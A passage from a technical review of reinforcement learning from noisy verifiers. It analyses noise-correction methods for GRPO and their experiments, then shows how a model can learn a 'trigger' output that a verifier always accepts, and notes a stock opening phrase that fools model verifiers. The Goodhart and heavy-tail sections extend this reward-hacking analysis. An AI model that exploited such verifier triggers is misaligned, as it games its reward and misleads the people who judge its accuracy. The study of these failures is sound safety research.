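The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because training can compare right and wrong answers only if the model produces both, and again because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when the parameters change.

If J is positive, p rises towards 1; if J is zero, p drifts; and if J is negative, p falls towards 0. In their Python experiment, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B for two epochs with artificially corrupted verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above about 0 and fell when it was below.

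They conclude that when J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, because p eventually reaches 0 whatever the noise. By the formula, a model that answers half of its attempts correctly learns at 70% of the speed it would have with perfect verdicts if the FPR is 0.1 and the FNR is 0.2, and at 10% of that speed if the FPR is 0.4 and the FNR is 0.5.

The slowdown gets worse as the model improves. Rad and colleagues show that p eventually shrinks as 1/t² with perfect verdicts but only as 1/t if there are any false negatives. Reducing wrong answers to 1% takes about 20/η with perfect verdicts and 57/η with the milder noise above. Reducing them to 0.1% takes about 63/η and 571/η. A real run stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning will usually mean lower final accuracy.

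J also does not fully determine how long training takes. At an FNR of 0.3 and no false positives, reaching 1% takes about 65 units, while at an FPR of 0.3 and no false negatives it takes about 24, although J is 0.7 in both cases. The difference comes from dividing by σ. When nearly every answer is correct and every correct answer passes, σ is small, so a rare rejected answer gets a large negative advantage. False negatives keep σ large, which makes that penalty smaller.

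The analysis assumes very large groups and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also covers only prompts that the model sometimes answers correctly, since at p = 1 the formula gives no change.

### How much random noise training tolerates

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the loss with Dr.GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They flipped correct verdicts at fixed rates during training and scored the final models against the true answers.

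| FPR, FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy falls gradually as J decreases to 0.3, where about a third of the verdicts are wrong, and then drops by about 15 points between 0.3 and 0.1. Tolerance for wrong verdicts varies between models. On the harder MATH benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.8% with clean verdicts and 52.6% at J = 0.3, whereas Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. Each of these figures comes from one training run.

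These losses may seem to favour a theorem in the same paper, which contradicts Rad's "fate" claim. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, noise lowers the accuracy to which GRPO finally converges. If the starting model is right with probability a₀ and each update finds the exact optimum, the next accuracy is

a = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − a₀)/a₀) · exp(−J / (βσ)) )

Noise makes the exponent smaller and so lowers accuracy, but the size of the effect depends on the penalty β. The experiments use β = 0.01, and σ cannot exceed 0.5, so even at J = 0.1 the exponent is at least 20. By the formula, a model that starts at 30% accuracy would then end with an error rate of about 5 in a billion. At β = 0.2, the same noise would cap accuracy at 54%, while training on clean verdicts would still pass 99.9%. The theorem is correct, but at β = 0.01 it cannot explain a fall from 74% to 48%. Slower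 learning within a fixed number of steps is a more likely cause.

### Why standardisation cancels a correction

The surrogate reward for two levels, (r̃ − FPR) / J, is a straight-line function of the observed reward. Standardisation removes any such change if its slope is positive. Replace each r̃ by c·r̃ + d with c above zero. The group mean becomes c·m + d and the standard deviation becomes c·s, so the advantage is

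(c r̃ᵢ + d − c m − d) / (c s) = (r̃ᵢ − m) / s

apart from the negligible ε. In the group with 2 accepted answers out of 8, the cleaning robot's surrogates of 1.6 and −0.4 have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The advantages come out as 1.73 and −0.58, exactly as before.

Centring and scaling the rewards cancels any correction that gives accepted answers a fixed value and rejected answers a lower one, because the standardised rewards depend only on the fraction of answers accepted. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both recognise this problem and change the standardisation step so that their corrections have an effect. Their experiments therefore compare algorithms that differ in more than the correction.

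### The backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction is the surrogate reward. They subtract the mean surrogate of the other answers in the group as a baseline, and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's own standard deviation. The FPR cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

(observed reward − mean observed reward of the other answers) / J

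The two error rates thus enter only through J, a constant multiplier. If the slowly changing scale follows the spread of the surrogates, J cancels as well.

The forward correction leaves the reward alone and multiplies the gradient of each answer by a weight, which depends on the verdict:

w = FNR for an accepted answer

w = FNR − 1 for a rejected answer

For a correct answer, the weight averages (1 − FNR) · FNR + FNR · (FNR − 1) = 0. For a wrong answer it averages FPR · FNR + (1 − FPR)(FNR − 1) = −J. Write G for the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, and assume that the verifier's errors are independent of G once it is known whether the answer is correct. The expected update is then −J times the average of G over wrong answers, weighted by their probability. But the average of G over all answers is zero, so the wrong answers' part is minus the correct answers' part, and the expected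 update equals

E[w G] = J · E[r G]

This is J times the gradient on true rewards. Cai and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method needs only the FNR and never divides by a small J.

The method does not really require the FNR either. Both weights are the observed reward minus the same constant:

w = r̃ − (1 − FNR)

Because G averages to zero, subtracting any constant from every reward, whether 0.5 or 10, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The uncorrected gradient E[r̃ G] is therefore also J · E[r G]. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues concede that such a constant does not affect the expected gradient, but say it can still matter in finite groups with clipping and a KL penalty.

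So the forward correction amounts to using a baseline of 1 − FNR, the acceptance rate of a model that is always right. When the model has accuracy a, the weights average −J(1 − a), so on balance they lower the probability of the answers the model has just written. For example, if the FPR is 0.1, the FNR is 0.2 and the model is right 20% of the time, accepted answers get a weight of 0.2, rejected answers get −0.8, and the average is −0.56. If the verifier rejects a whole group, that group contributes nothing to the ordinary GRPO update, whereas the forward correction lowers the probability of every answer in it. This may help the model move away from approaches that keep failing.

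The baseline increases variance. In the same example, the mean squared weight is 0.50, whereas using the mean observed reward as the baseline would give 0.18. After rescaling both methods to the same expected step, the forward correction has a mean square of 1.0 and the backward correction about 0.4. The claim that the forward correction has lower variance because it avoids dividing by J is mistaken, since the division enlarges the signal as much as the noise. The two baselines become equally good only as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

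Constant offsets in the reward matter when the verifier marks every step of a solution and the number of steps can vary. Cai and colleagues describe versions of both corrections for this case, in which each step's value also counts towards all earlier steps. Before any baseline, a correct step earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0 under the backward correction, while under the forward correction they earn 0 and −J. A model can therefore gain from padding its answer with correct steps under the backward correction but not under the forward one, so the two no longer lead to the same behaviour.

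### Estimating the FNR during training

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one in an unexpected format. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model used as a second verifier.

Suppose that the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. TinyV rechecks 60 of the rejections and overturns 6. Since the recheck covers a tenth of the rejections, there are probably about 6 / 0.1 = 60 correct answers among them. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, the model wrote 460 correct answers in total, and the checker missed

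60 / (60 + 400) = 13%

The formula in the paper's main text divides by the number of overturned answers alone. That would give 60 / 6 = 10, which is impossible for a rate. The formula has the correct denominator in two appendices, so this is presumably a misprint.

With one batch of 60 rechecks, the share of overturned answers has a standard error of about 4 points, which puts the FNR between 8% and 17%. The method therefore keeps a running average in which each new estimate has a weight of 10%. This cuts the standard error of the FNR to about 1 point but makes the estimate respond more slowly to changes in the model.

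Assuming that every accepted answer is correct has little effect on the estimate here. If 40 of the 400 were wrong, the FNR would be 60 / 420, or 14%. TinyV's own mistakes matter more. If 3 of the 6 overturned answers were wrong, the true FNR would be 30 / 430, or 7%. Such mistakes are plausible. Cai and colleagues examined the verdicts on 500 maths answers and found that the rule-based checker had rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model verifier had accepted 168 wrong ones.

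Figures from one TinyV run suggest that the formula greatly overestimates the FNR. TinyV rechecked 9.3% of all answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and overturned 27% of the rejections it rechecked. If it rechecked a tenth of the rejections, the checker must have rejected 93% of all answers, and the formula then gives an FNR of about 78%. The forward weights would be 0.78 for an accepted answer and −0.22 for a rejected one. This is the same as subtracting a baseline of 0.22 from a reward of 1 or 0, which is reasonable for a model whose answers the checker accepts 7% of the time, whatever the true FNR was.

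### Tests of the backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues trained four small models on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, with eight answers per prompt. They used the rule-based checker as the main verifier and compared it with TinyV's verdicts alone, with the checker plus rechecks, and with the forward correction on top of the rechecks. These are the average accuracies on six maths benchmarks:

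| Model | Before training | Checker only | TinyV only | Checker and rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points on every model. The gain was less consistent for the chance that at least one of eight answers is right. The correction raised that chance by 2.9 and 1.3 points on two models and lowered it by 0.2 and 0.9 points on the other two.

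The rechecks alone lowered average accuracy on three of the four models, although they are meant to restore lost rewards to correct answers. TinyV's false positives could explain this. The drop also makes it unlikely that the corrected runs did better because their rewards were more accurate.

Cai and colleagues also corrupted the verdicts artificially, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. Both corrections did better than uncorrected training and came close to training on clean verdicts. When they deliberately gave the methods wrong error rates, the forward correction hardly changed. Its curve should be flat because its expected gradient does not depend on the FNR, though they call this robustness. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the noise, which amounts to taking larger steps. It multiplies the centred reward by 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 at the true rates, and by 1.25 to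 1.67 over their range of wrong values.

Without correction, training on noisy rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 28.4% to 19.4% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. With either the backward or the forward correction, the scores stayed at their original level. In another test, the FPR was 0.2, and the FNR was 0.05 for answers in the standard format and 0.45 for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

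J was 0.7 in the artificial-noise setting and at least 0.35 for both formats in the other test. By Rad's analysis, all these models should still have learned, only more slowly, so any decline below a model's starting performance was probably caused by unstable training. Ordinary GRPO scales every mixed group to the same spread, while the corrected versions use fixed scales and, in the forward case, a fixed baseline. The corrected versions may therefore have done better because their updates were smaller or steadier. A run using uncorrected rewards with the same fixed scale and an arbitrary constant as baseline would show how much of the gain comes from using the error rates, but Cai and colleagues don't report one.

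### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues apply the surrogate reward to both Dr.GRPO and GRPO. Before training, they measure the FPR and FNR on a held-out fifth of the data. They spoil the correct answer in half of these examples by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, then count how often the reward model rejects correct answers and accepts spoiled ones. For GSM8K, this should give 747 correct and 747 spoiled answers.

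The reported rates do not fit 747 cases. For one reward model they are 0.2157 and 0.3235, which match 22 and 33 out of 102 but no whole number out of 747. With about 100 cases of each kind, J would be 0.46 with a standard error of 0.06, so the true multiplier 1/J could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.9. Answers with altered numbers may also be easier to catch than the wrong answers a model writes itself, so the measured FPR may be too low.

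#### With a fixed scale

In Dr.GRPO, the correction only divides the centred observed reward by J. It raised accuracy in all ten GSM8K settings in the table of tolerated noise above. The gains for Qwen3-0.6B grew steadily as J fell, from 0.7 points at J = 0.8 to 8.0 at J = 0.1. Llama-3.2-1B gained between 3.6 and 15.5 points. On MATH, the correction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.2% at J = 0.7 and from 24.9% to 31.6% at J = 0.3. With clean verdicts, the model reached 52.2%.

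The same method helped with real reward models, which the researchers turned into two-level verifiers by accepting every answer with a positive score:

| Task and reward model | FPR, FNR | Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216, 0.324 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216, 0.324 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020, 0.392 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
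| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020, 0.392 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS (code), RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53, 0.233 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS (code), RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53, 0.233 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a single score near 70% has a standard error of 1.3 points, and each setting has only one training run. The smaller gains are therefore uncertain on their own, but every comparison favours the correction, so Dr.GRPO probably trains better with division by J.

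Egashira and colleagues object that such a correction amounts to a change of learning rate. They are right for plain gradient descent, where multiplying every advantage by 1/J is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1/J, apart from the KL term. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that wrong estimates of the FPR and FNR only rescale the objective, which supports the same conclusion.

Their experiments, however, use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size, so scaling the whole gradient by a constant has almost no effect. The correction scales the reward but not the KL penalty, so dividing the reward by J is nearly the same as multiplying the penalty's coefficient β by J. This is like lowering β from 0.01 to 0.007 at J = 0.7, and to 0.001 at J = 0.1.

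This explanation fits some of the results better than the removal of bias does. Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% when trained on corrected noisy verdicts at J = 0.7 but only 65.7% when trained on clean ones. An unbiased correction can at best match the clean gradient on average, and it adds variance. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. It is at least as plausible that β = 0.01 was too high for this model and that a lower penalty would also have improved the clean run.

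A short experiment with clipping also points to step size. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps at three noise levels. The correction added 5.6 to 6.7 points without clipping and 4.0 to 7.7 with the common 20% limit. With limits of 10% downwards and 15% upwards, it added about 1 point at the two lower noise levels and lost 1.2 at the highest. They fairly conclude that clipping cannot replace the correction. But tight limits would remove the gain if it came from stronger updates, and would not obviously do so if it came from unbiased rewards. Uncorrected runs with β multiplied by J would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper has none.

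#### With an estimated standard deviation

For GRPO itself, noise does more than rescale the whole update. On a prompt with true standard deviation σ_true and observed standard deviation σ, El Mansouri and colleagues show that the noisy gradient is the clean one times

J · σ_true / σ

which differs between prompts. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, this factor is 0.70 where the model is right half the time and 0.47 where it is right 90% of the time. Noise thus shifts the weight of training away from the prompts that the model has nearly mastered.

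They restore the balance by dividing the centred surrogates by √Z, where Z is an estimate of the true variance. It is the variance of the surrogates minus the part that comes from the verifier's errors:

Z = Var(r̂) − [ r̄ FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − r̄) FPR(1 − FPR) ] / J²

Here r̄ is the group's mean surrogate reward, which estimates the share of correct answers. Standardisation cancels a straight-line change to the rewards, but it does not cancel this correction, because the correction depends on how many answers in the group passed.

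The estimate Z is rough because the experiments use only five answers per prompt. At an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, the correction multiplies the ordinary GRPO advantages by 2.2 if the verifier accepts one answer and by 1.3 to 1.4 if it accepts two, three or four. For the error rates of either maths reward model, Z is negative when four of the five answers pass. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive constant, and dividing by its square root can produce a very large advantage for that group. The update therefore need not be right on average, even though Z is.

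El Mansouri and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K to compare this version with uncorrected GRPO and with a version that used the surrogates but divided by their own standard deviation.

| Source of noise | Uncorrected | Surrogates, own standard deviation | Surrogates, √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, FPR 0.2 and FNR 0.1 | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

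The √Z version scored highest each time, beating uncorrected GRPO by 2.2 to 2.8 points. The first two columns describe the same algorithm, because standardisation cancels the surrogates, as their derivation shows. The differences between these columns, 0.3, 3.7 and 0.8 points, can only come from chance or implementation details, so the middle column is not evidence for their claim that correcting the mean without the variance makes training worse. One of these differences is larger than any gain from √Z, so three single runs cannot establish that the variance correction helps.

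## Why the noise model fails when the agent chooses what to visit

The corrections for sensors and verifiers treat the FPR and FNR as fixed numbers. If errors are more common in some states or outputs than in others, the rates also depend on how often the agent visits those states or produces those outputs. Training changes these frequencies, so a correction that is accurate at the start can be badly wrong by the end.

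### The confusion matrix as an average over the policy

Wang and colleagues first define the noise as a function of the state and the true reward, and then restrict themselves to error rates that are the same in every state. That restriction matters for their guarantees, since Everitt and colleagues had proved that unrestricted reward corruption can mislead any agent. Without it, every state-action pair has its own probabilities. Let c_k(s, a) be the probability of observing level k after action a in state s, and let d_π(s, a) be the share of its steps that policy π spends on that pair. Anyone who measures the confusion matrix while the agent follows π then finds

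c_jk(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) c_k(s, a) / Σ d_π(s, a)

where both sums run over the pairs whose true reward is level j. Each row of the matrix is an average, and the policy supplies the weights.

In language model training, where each answer y gets one verdict, the weights are the probabilities π(y). If A(y) is the probability that the verifier accepts y, then

FPR(π) = Σ π(y) A(y) / Σ π(y), summed over wrong answers

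FNR(π) = Σ π(y) (1 − A(y)) / Σ π(y), summed over correct answers

If A(y) is the same for all wrong answers, it factors out of the sum, π cancels and the FPR is constant. This is class-conditional noise. Otherwise, the FPR can change whenever π does, as it did when the cleaning robot learnt to park in the sun.

### A trigger that the verifier always accepts

Suppose a model answers maths questions in one of two ways. It can make an honest attempt, which is correct 60% of the time. The verifier accepts 95% of the correct attempts and 1% of the wrong ones. Or it can use a trigger, a feature of the output that makes the verifier accept it every time, although the answer is never correct. Real triggers are less reliable. Cai and colleagues cite a stock opening phrase that makes model verifiers accept between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers. In this example, 1% of the model's outputs use the trigger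 at first.

Out of 1,000 outputs, 594 are correct, 396 are wrong honest attempts and 10 are triggers. The verifier accepts about 4 of the wrong attempts and all 10 triggers, so the FPR is 14 / 406, or 3.4%. With an FNR of 5%, J is 0.916. Honest attempts pass 57.4% of the time, and the average corrected rewards are

honest attempt: (0.574 − 0.034) / 0.916 = 0.59

trigger: (1 − 0.034) / 0.916 = 1.05

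The true rewards are 0.6 for honest attempts and 0 for the trigger. The correction is nearly exact for honest attempts but badly wrong for the trigger, which receives more reward than a correct answer does. The trigger's reward exceeds that of honest attempts by 0.43 without the correction and by 0.47 with it.

Measuring the rates again during training does not repair this. The table assumes that someone knows the exact FPR and FNR at every stage.

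| Share of trigger outputs | FPR | J | Reward if accepted (and so for the trigger) | Reward if rejected | Average for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.916 | 1.05 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 22.5% | 0.725 | 1.07 | −0.31 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 71.7% | 0.233 | 1.21 | −3.08 | −0.61 |
| 80% | 91.0% | 0.040 | 2.25 | −22.75 | −8.40 |
| 90% | 95.8% | −0.008 | −5.35 | 121.7 | 48.8 |
| 99% | 99.6% | −0.046 | −0.09 | 21.6 | 9.17 |

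In each row, the corrected reward averaged over all outputs equals the model's true accuracy. At a 50% share, for example, it is 0.5 × 1.21 − 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.30. Average error rates can guarantee only that the surrogate is unbiased for the policy as a whole. The surrogate still ranks the trigger above honesty until the trigger makes up 88% of outputs.

At that point J passes through zero and the corrected rewards change sign. At a 99% share, the correction gives any rejected output a reward of 21.6. A wrong honest attempt receives 21.4 on average and a correct one receives 1, so the model would learn to produce outputs that get rejected. Once it did, the FPR would fall, J would turn positive and the trigger would be rewarded again.

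In their code, Cai and colleagues keep J above a small positive constant. If that constant were 0.01, the reward at a 99% share would be 0.4 for acceptance and −99.6 for rejection, which would lock the trigger in.

The online estimate of the FNR would not reveal the problem either, because it rechecks only rejected answers and counts every trigger output as correct. In this example, it would start at 4.9%, close to the true 5%, and fall to 0.03% as trigger outputs came to dominate. The running average would fall too, making the verifier seem almost perfect.

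A manual check before training could also miss the trigger. Only 2.5% of the wrong outputs contain it at the start, so there is a 29% chance that a sample of 50 wrong outputs won't include it.

### The covariance left in the policy gradient

The same failure shows up in the gradient. For each answer y with true reward r(y), define

δ(y) = A(y) − FPR − J · r(y)

This is how much more often the verifier accepts y than it accepts the model's average answer of the same correctness. By construction, δ averages to zero over the model's correct answers and also over its wrong ones. If G is again the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, the expected update on observed rewards is

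E[r̃ G] = FPR · E[G] + J · E[r G] + E[δ G]

The first term is zero, and the second is J times the true gradient, as under class-conditional noise. What remains is E[δ G], and since δ averages to zero at each level of true reward, it is a covariance:

E[δ G] = P(correct) · Cov(δ, G | correct) + P(wrong) · Cov(δ, G | wrong)

Cai and colleagues reach the equivalent result for their forward weights in an appendix. They conclude that the correction needs a stronger verifier, or a model of how reliable the verifier is on each answer, when superficial cues both predict the verdict and affect what the model writes. Their backward correction divides the whole update by J, which restores the size of the true gradient but enlarges the covariance by the same factor.

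If δ is held at its current values, the covariance E[δ G] is the gradient of the policy's average δ, so every update shifts probability towards answers that the verifier overrates. The update also changes δ, because δ contains averages that depend on the policy.

In the trigger example, let a single parameter set the log-odds of using the trigger. G is then 0.99 for a trigger output and −0.01 for an honest one. δ is 0.966 for the trigger, −0.024 for a wrong honest attempt and 0 for a correct one. The two parts of the update are

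J · E[r G] = 0.916 × 0.594 × (−0.01) = −0.0054

E[δ G] = 0.01 × 0.966 × 0.99 + 0.396 × (−0.024) × (−0.01) = 0.0097

The true gradient points away from the trigger, but the bias towards the trigger is larger, so their sum points towards it with a size of 0.0042. When half the outputs use the trigger, the push towards it is 25 times as strong.

The model does not always learn to exploit the verifier's bias. If the verifier accepted the trigger only half of the time, honest attempts would pass more often and the model would stop using the trigger. But a trigger that always works earns more reward than honest attempts even when they are all correct, because the verifier rejects 5% of correct attempts. These false negatives look harmless in the analysis of random noise, but here they give the trigger its advantage.

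How often the model initially produces the trigger also matters. Cai and colleagues train on batches of 128 questions with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers per step. A trigger with a frequency of 1% appears about ten times per step, and a one-in-a-million trigger appears about once in a thousand steps. GRPO reinforces the trigger most on questions the model can't solve. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth output is a trigger, the trigger's advantage is 2.65 and that of each other answer is −0.38.

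Some covariances are harmless or even useful, which explains why the corrections tolerated uneven false negatives in Cai and colleagues' test with format-dependent noise. Only the FNR varied with the format, so the covariance favoured answers in the standard format, and a model loses no accuracy by writing that way. Their verifier chose which verdicts to flip by hashing the question's source, the reference answer and the solution's text. An identical solution therefore always got the same verdict, but the wrong solutions that passed had nothing in common that a model could learn. The test included no learnable pattern of false positives. When Egashira and colleagues gave a verifier such a pattern, its FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

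### Majority voting on a consistently wrong reward

Wang and colleagues' voting procedure would not detect a trigger either. When the cleaning robot parks in the sun, every vote is for "clean", so the procedure records a high true reward and no errors for that pair.

Suppose the robot has the same number of readings for mopping (90% of them "clean"), for parking in the sun (all "clean") and for driving past (all "dirty"). Voting puts mopping and parking at the high level, so the estimated FPR is 0 and the estimated FNR is 5%, the average of mopping's 10% and parking's 0%. The real FPR is 50% and the real FNR is 10%. With the estimated rates, the surrogate rewards average 0.95 for mopping and 1.05 for parking.

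As the robot parks more, the estimates increasingly understate the sensor's errors. When it has almost stopped cleaning, with 99 parking readings for each mopping reading, the estimated FNR is 0.1%.

Expectation-maximisation does no better. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, each "clean" reading multiplies the odds that the true reward is high by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Starting from even odds, ten such readings in a row give 276,000 to 1. This is correct if the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the error is a fixed property of the tile, the last nine readings add no information, and the odds should stay at 3.5 to 1.

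### Selection when errors are independent of quality

Even without a trigger, the option with the highest measured value tends to be overestimated. Suppose ten policies have the same true value, and each measurement has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each measurement is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 above the true value. With 100 policies the excess is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen option's value can fall substantially short of its estimate.

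The excess shrinks if the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in the simulation behind some of the original paper's figures, but this pattern still holds.

Q-learning has the same problem inside its update, which uses the largest of the estimated action values in the next state. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, the largest estimate is too high by 0.15 on average.

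In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the decision maker combines each measurement with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. If true values are normally distributed around 0 with variance v, and the error is normal with variance e, the best estimate of the true value is the measurement multiplied by v / (v + e). With v = 1, a measurement of 2.0 with error variance 3 shrinks to 0.5, while a measurement of 1.2 with error variance 0.5 shrinks to 0.8, so the option with the lower measurement is the better choice. When all measurements are equally noisy, shrinking them makes the expectations more realistic but leaves their order unchanged. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar 2007 article, notes that both that article and Smith and Winkler's use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data also inform the prior.

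#### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure stops being reliable when people optimise it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into four kinds. Their regressional kind is the optimiser's curse in a different setting. The measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. They write that this effect "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, with Bayesian inference. Both are right, because Bayesian shrinkage removes the disappointment but can't tell which of two equally promising options had the lucky error.

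Regressional Goodhart is also mild. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, an option with a measured value of 6 has an expected true value of 3, while an option with a measured value of 4 has an expected true value of 2, so stronger selection still helps.

The trigger example is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves a system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. In the trigger example, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 97.6% at the start to 0.6% at a 99% trigger share, although the verifier has not changed. The example also resembles their "cobra effect", where an incentive leads an agent to change something the designer assumed would stay constant, here the frequency of the trigger.

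### Light and heavy tails

How much harm independent errors do depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−λx) with λ > 0. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and studies the average V among outputs with U above a threshold t.

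If the error X and the true reward V are independent, V has no upper limit and the tail of X falls off fast enough, the average V among outputs whose total X + V exceeds t grows without bound as t rises. This happens because a high total usually comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high X together. If X instead has a heavy tail (of a slightly stricter kind) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V falls back to its value without any selection, because a high total usually comes from one enormous error that is unrelated to V.

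For example, let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the error takes one of two forms. In the first, it is normal with variance 1. In the second, it is +100 for one output in a thousand and zero for the rest. The second error is bounded, so it is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it behaves like a heavy-tailed error over this range.

| Threshold for the observed reward | Average true reward, normal error | Average true reward, rare large error |
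|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.001 |

The rare error does less harm at low thresholds, because 99.9% of the rewards are exact, but it ruins the selection at thresholds above 3. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion for power laws. If the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

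#### The KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. For any target, however high, some policy reaches that average observed reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction raises the probability of very rare, very high rewards. Suppose that the starting model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs has the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003. If the rewards were normal with variance 1, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.

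When the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, the penalty works, in that weakening it makes the true reward grow without limit. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(U/β), where U = V + X is the observed reward and β is the weight of the penalty. This factor is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the error doesn't reduce the gain in V. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, the mean of each rises by 1/β, so half of the gain in U comes from V.

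Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the reward distributions from two open reward models. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did those that a smaller model gave to random strings. Starling's results on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. They conclude that the reward models are probably light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

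A verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1 avoids the heavy-tail problem because its reward is bounded. But the trigger still works, since an error of only 1 is enough when the model can repeat it at will. A strong KL penalty can limit how often the model uses the trigger. Suppose the model from the trigger example can also learn to give only correct answers. With β = 0.1, the optimal-policy formula gives 97.3% correct answers and 2.7% triggers. With β = 0.01, triggers make up 71% of outputs, and with β = 0.001, the value Cai and colleagues use, they make up practically all of them.

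#### When independence fails

The reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. They suspect that dependence between the two explains why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true performance.

Error with mean zero at every level of true reward doesn't guarantee that selecting for higher measured reward will keep improving the true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for outputs with V between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. Because outputs with a high true reward are measured exactly, nearly every output above a high threshold is a mediocre one with a large error. Kwa and colleagues say the average V above the threshold approaches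 0 as the threshold rises, but it should approach 1, because mediocre outputs with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass. With either limit, further selection stops producing better outputs.

### Sampling the reward again

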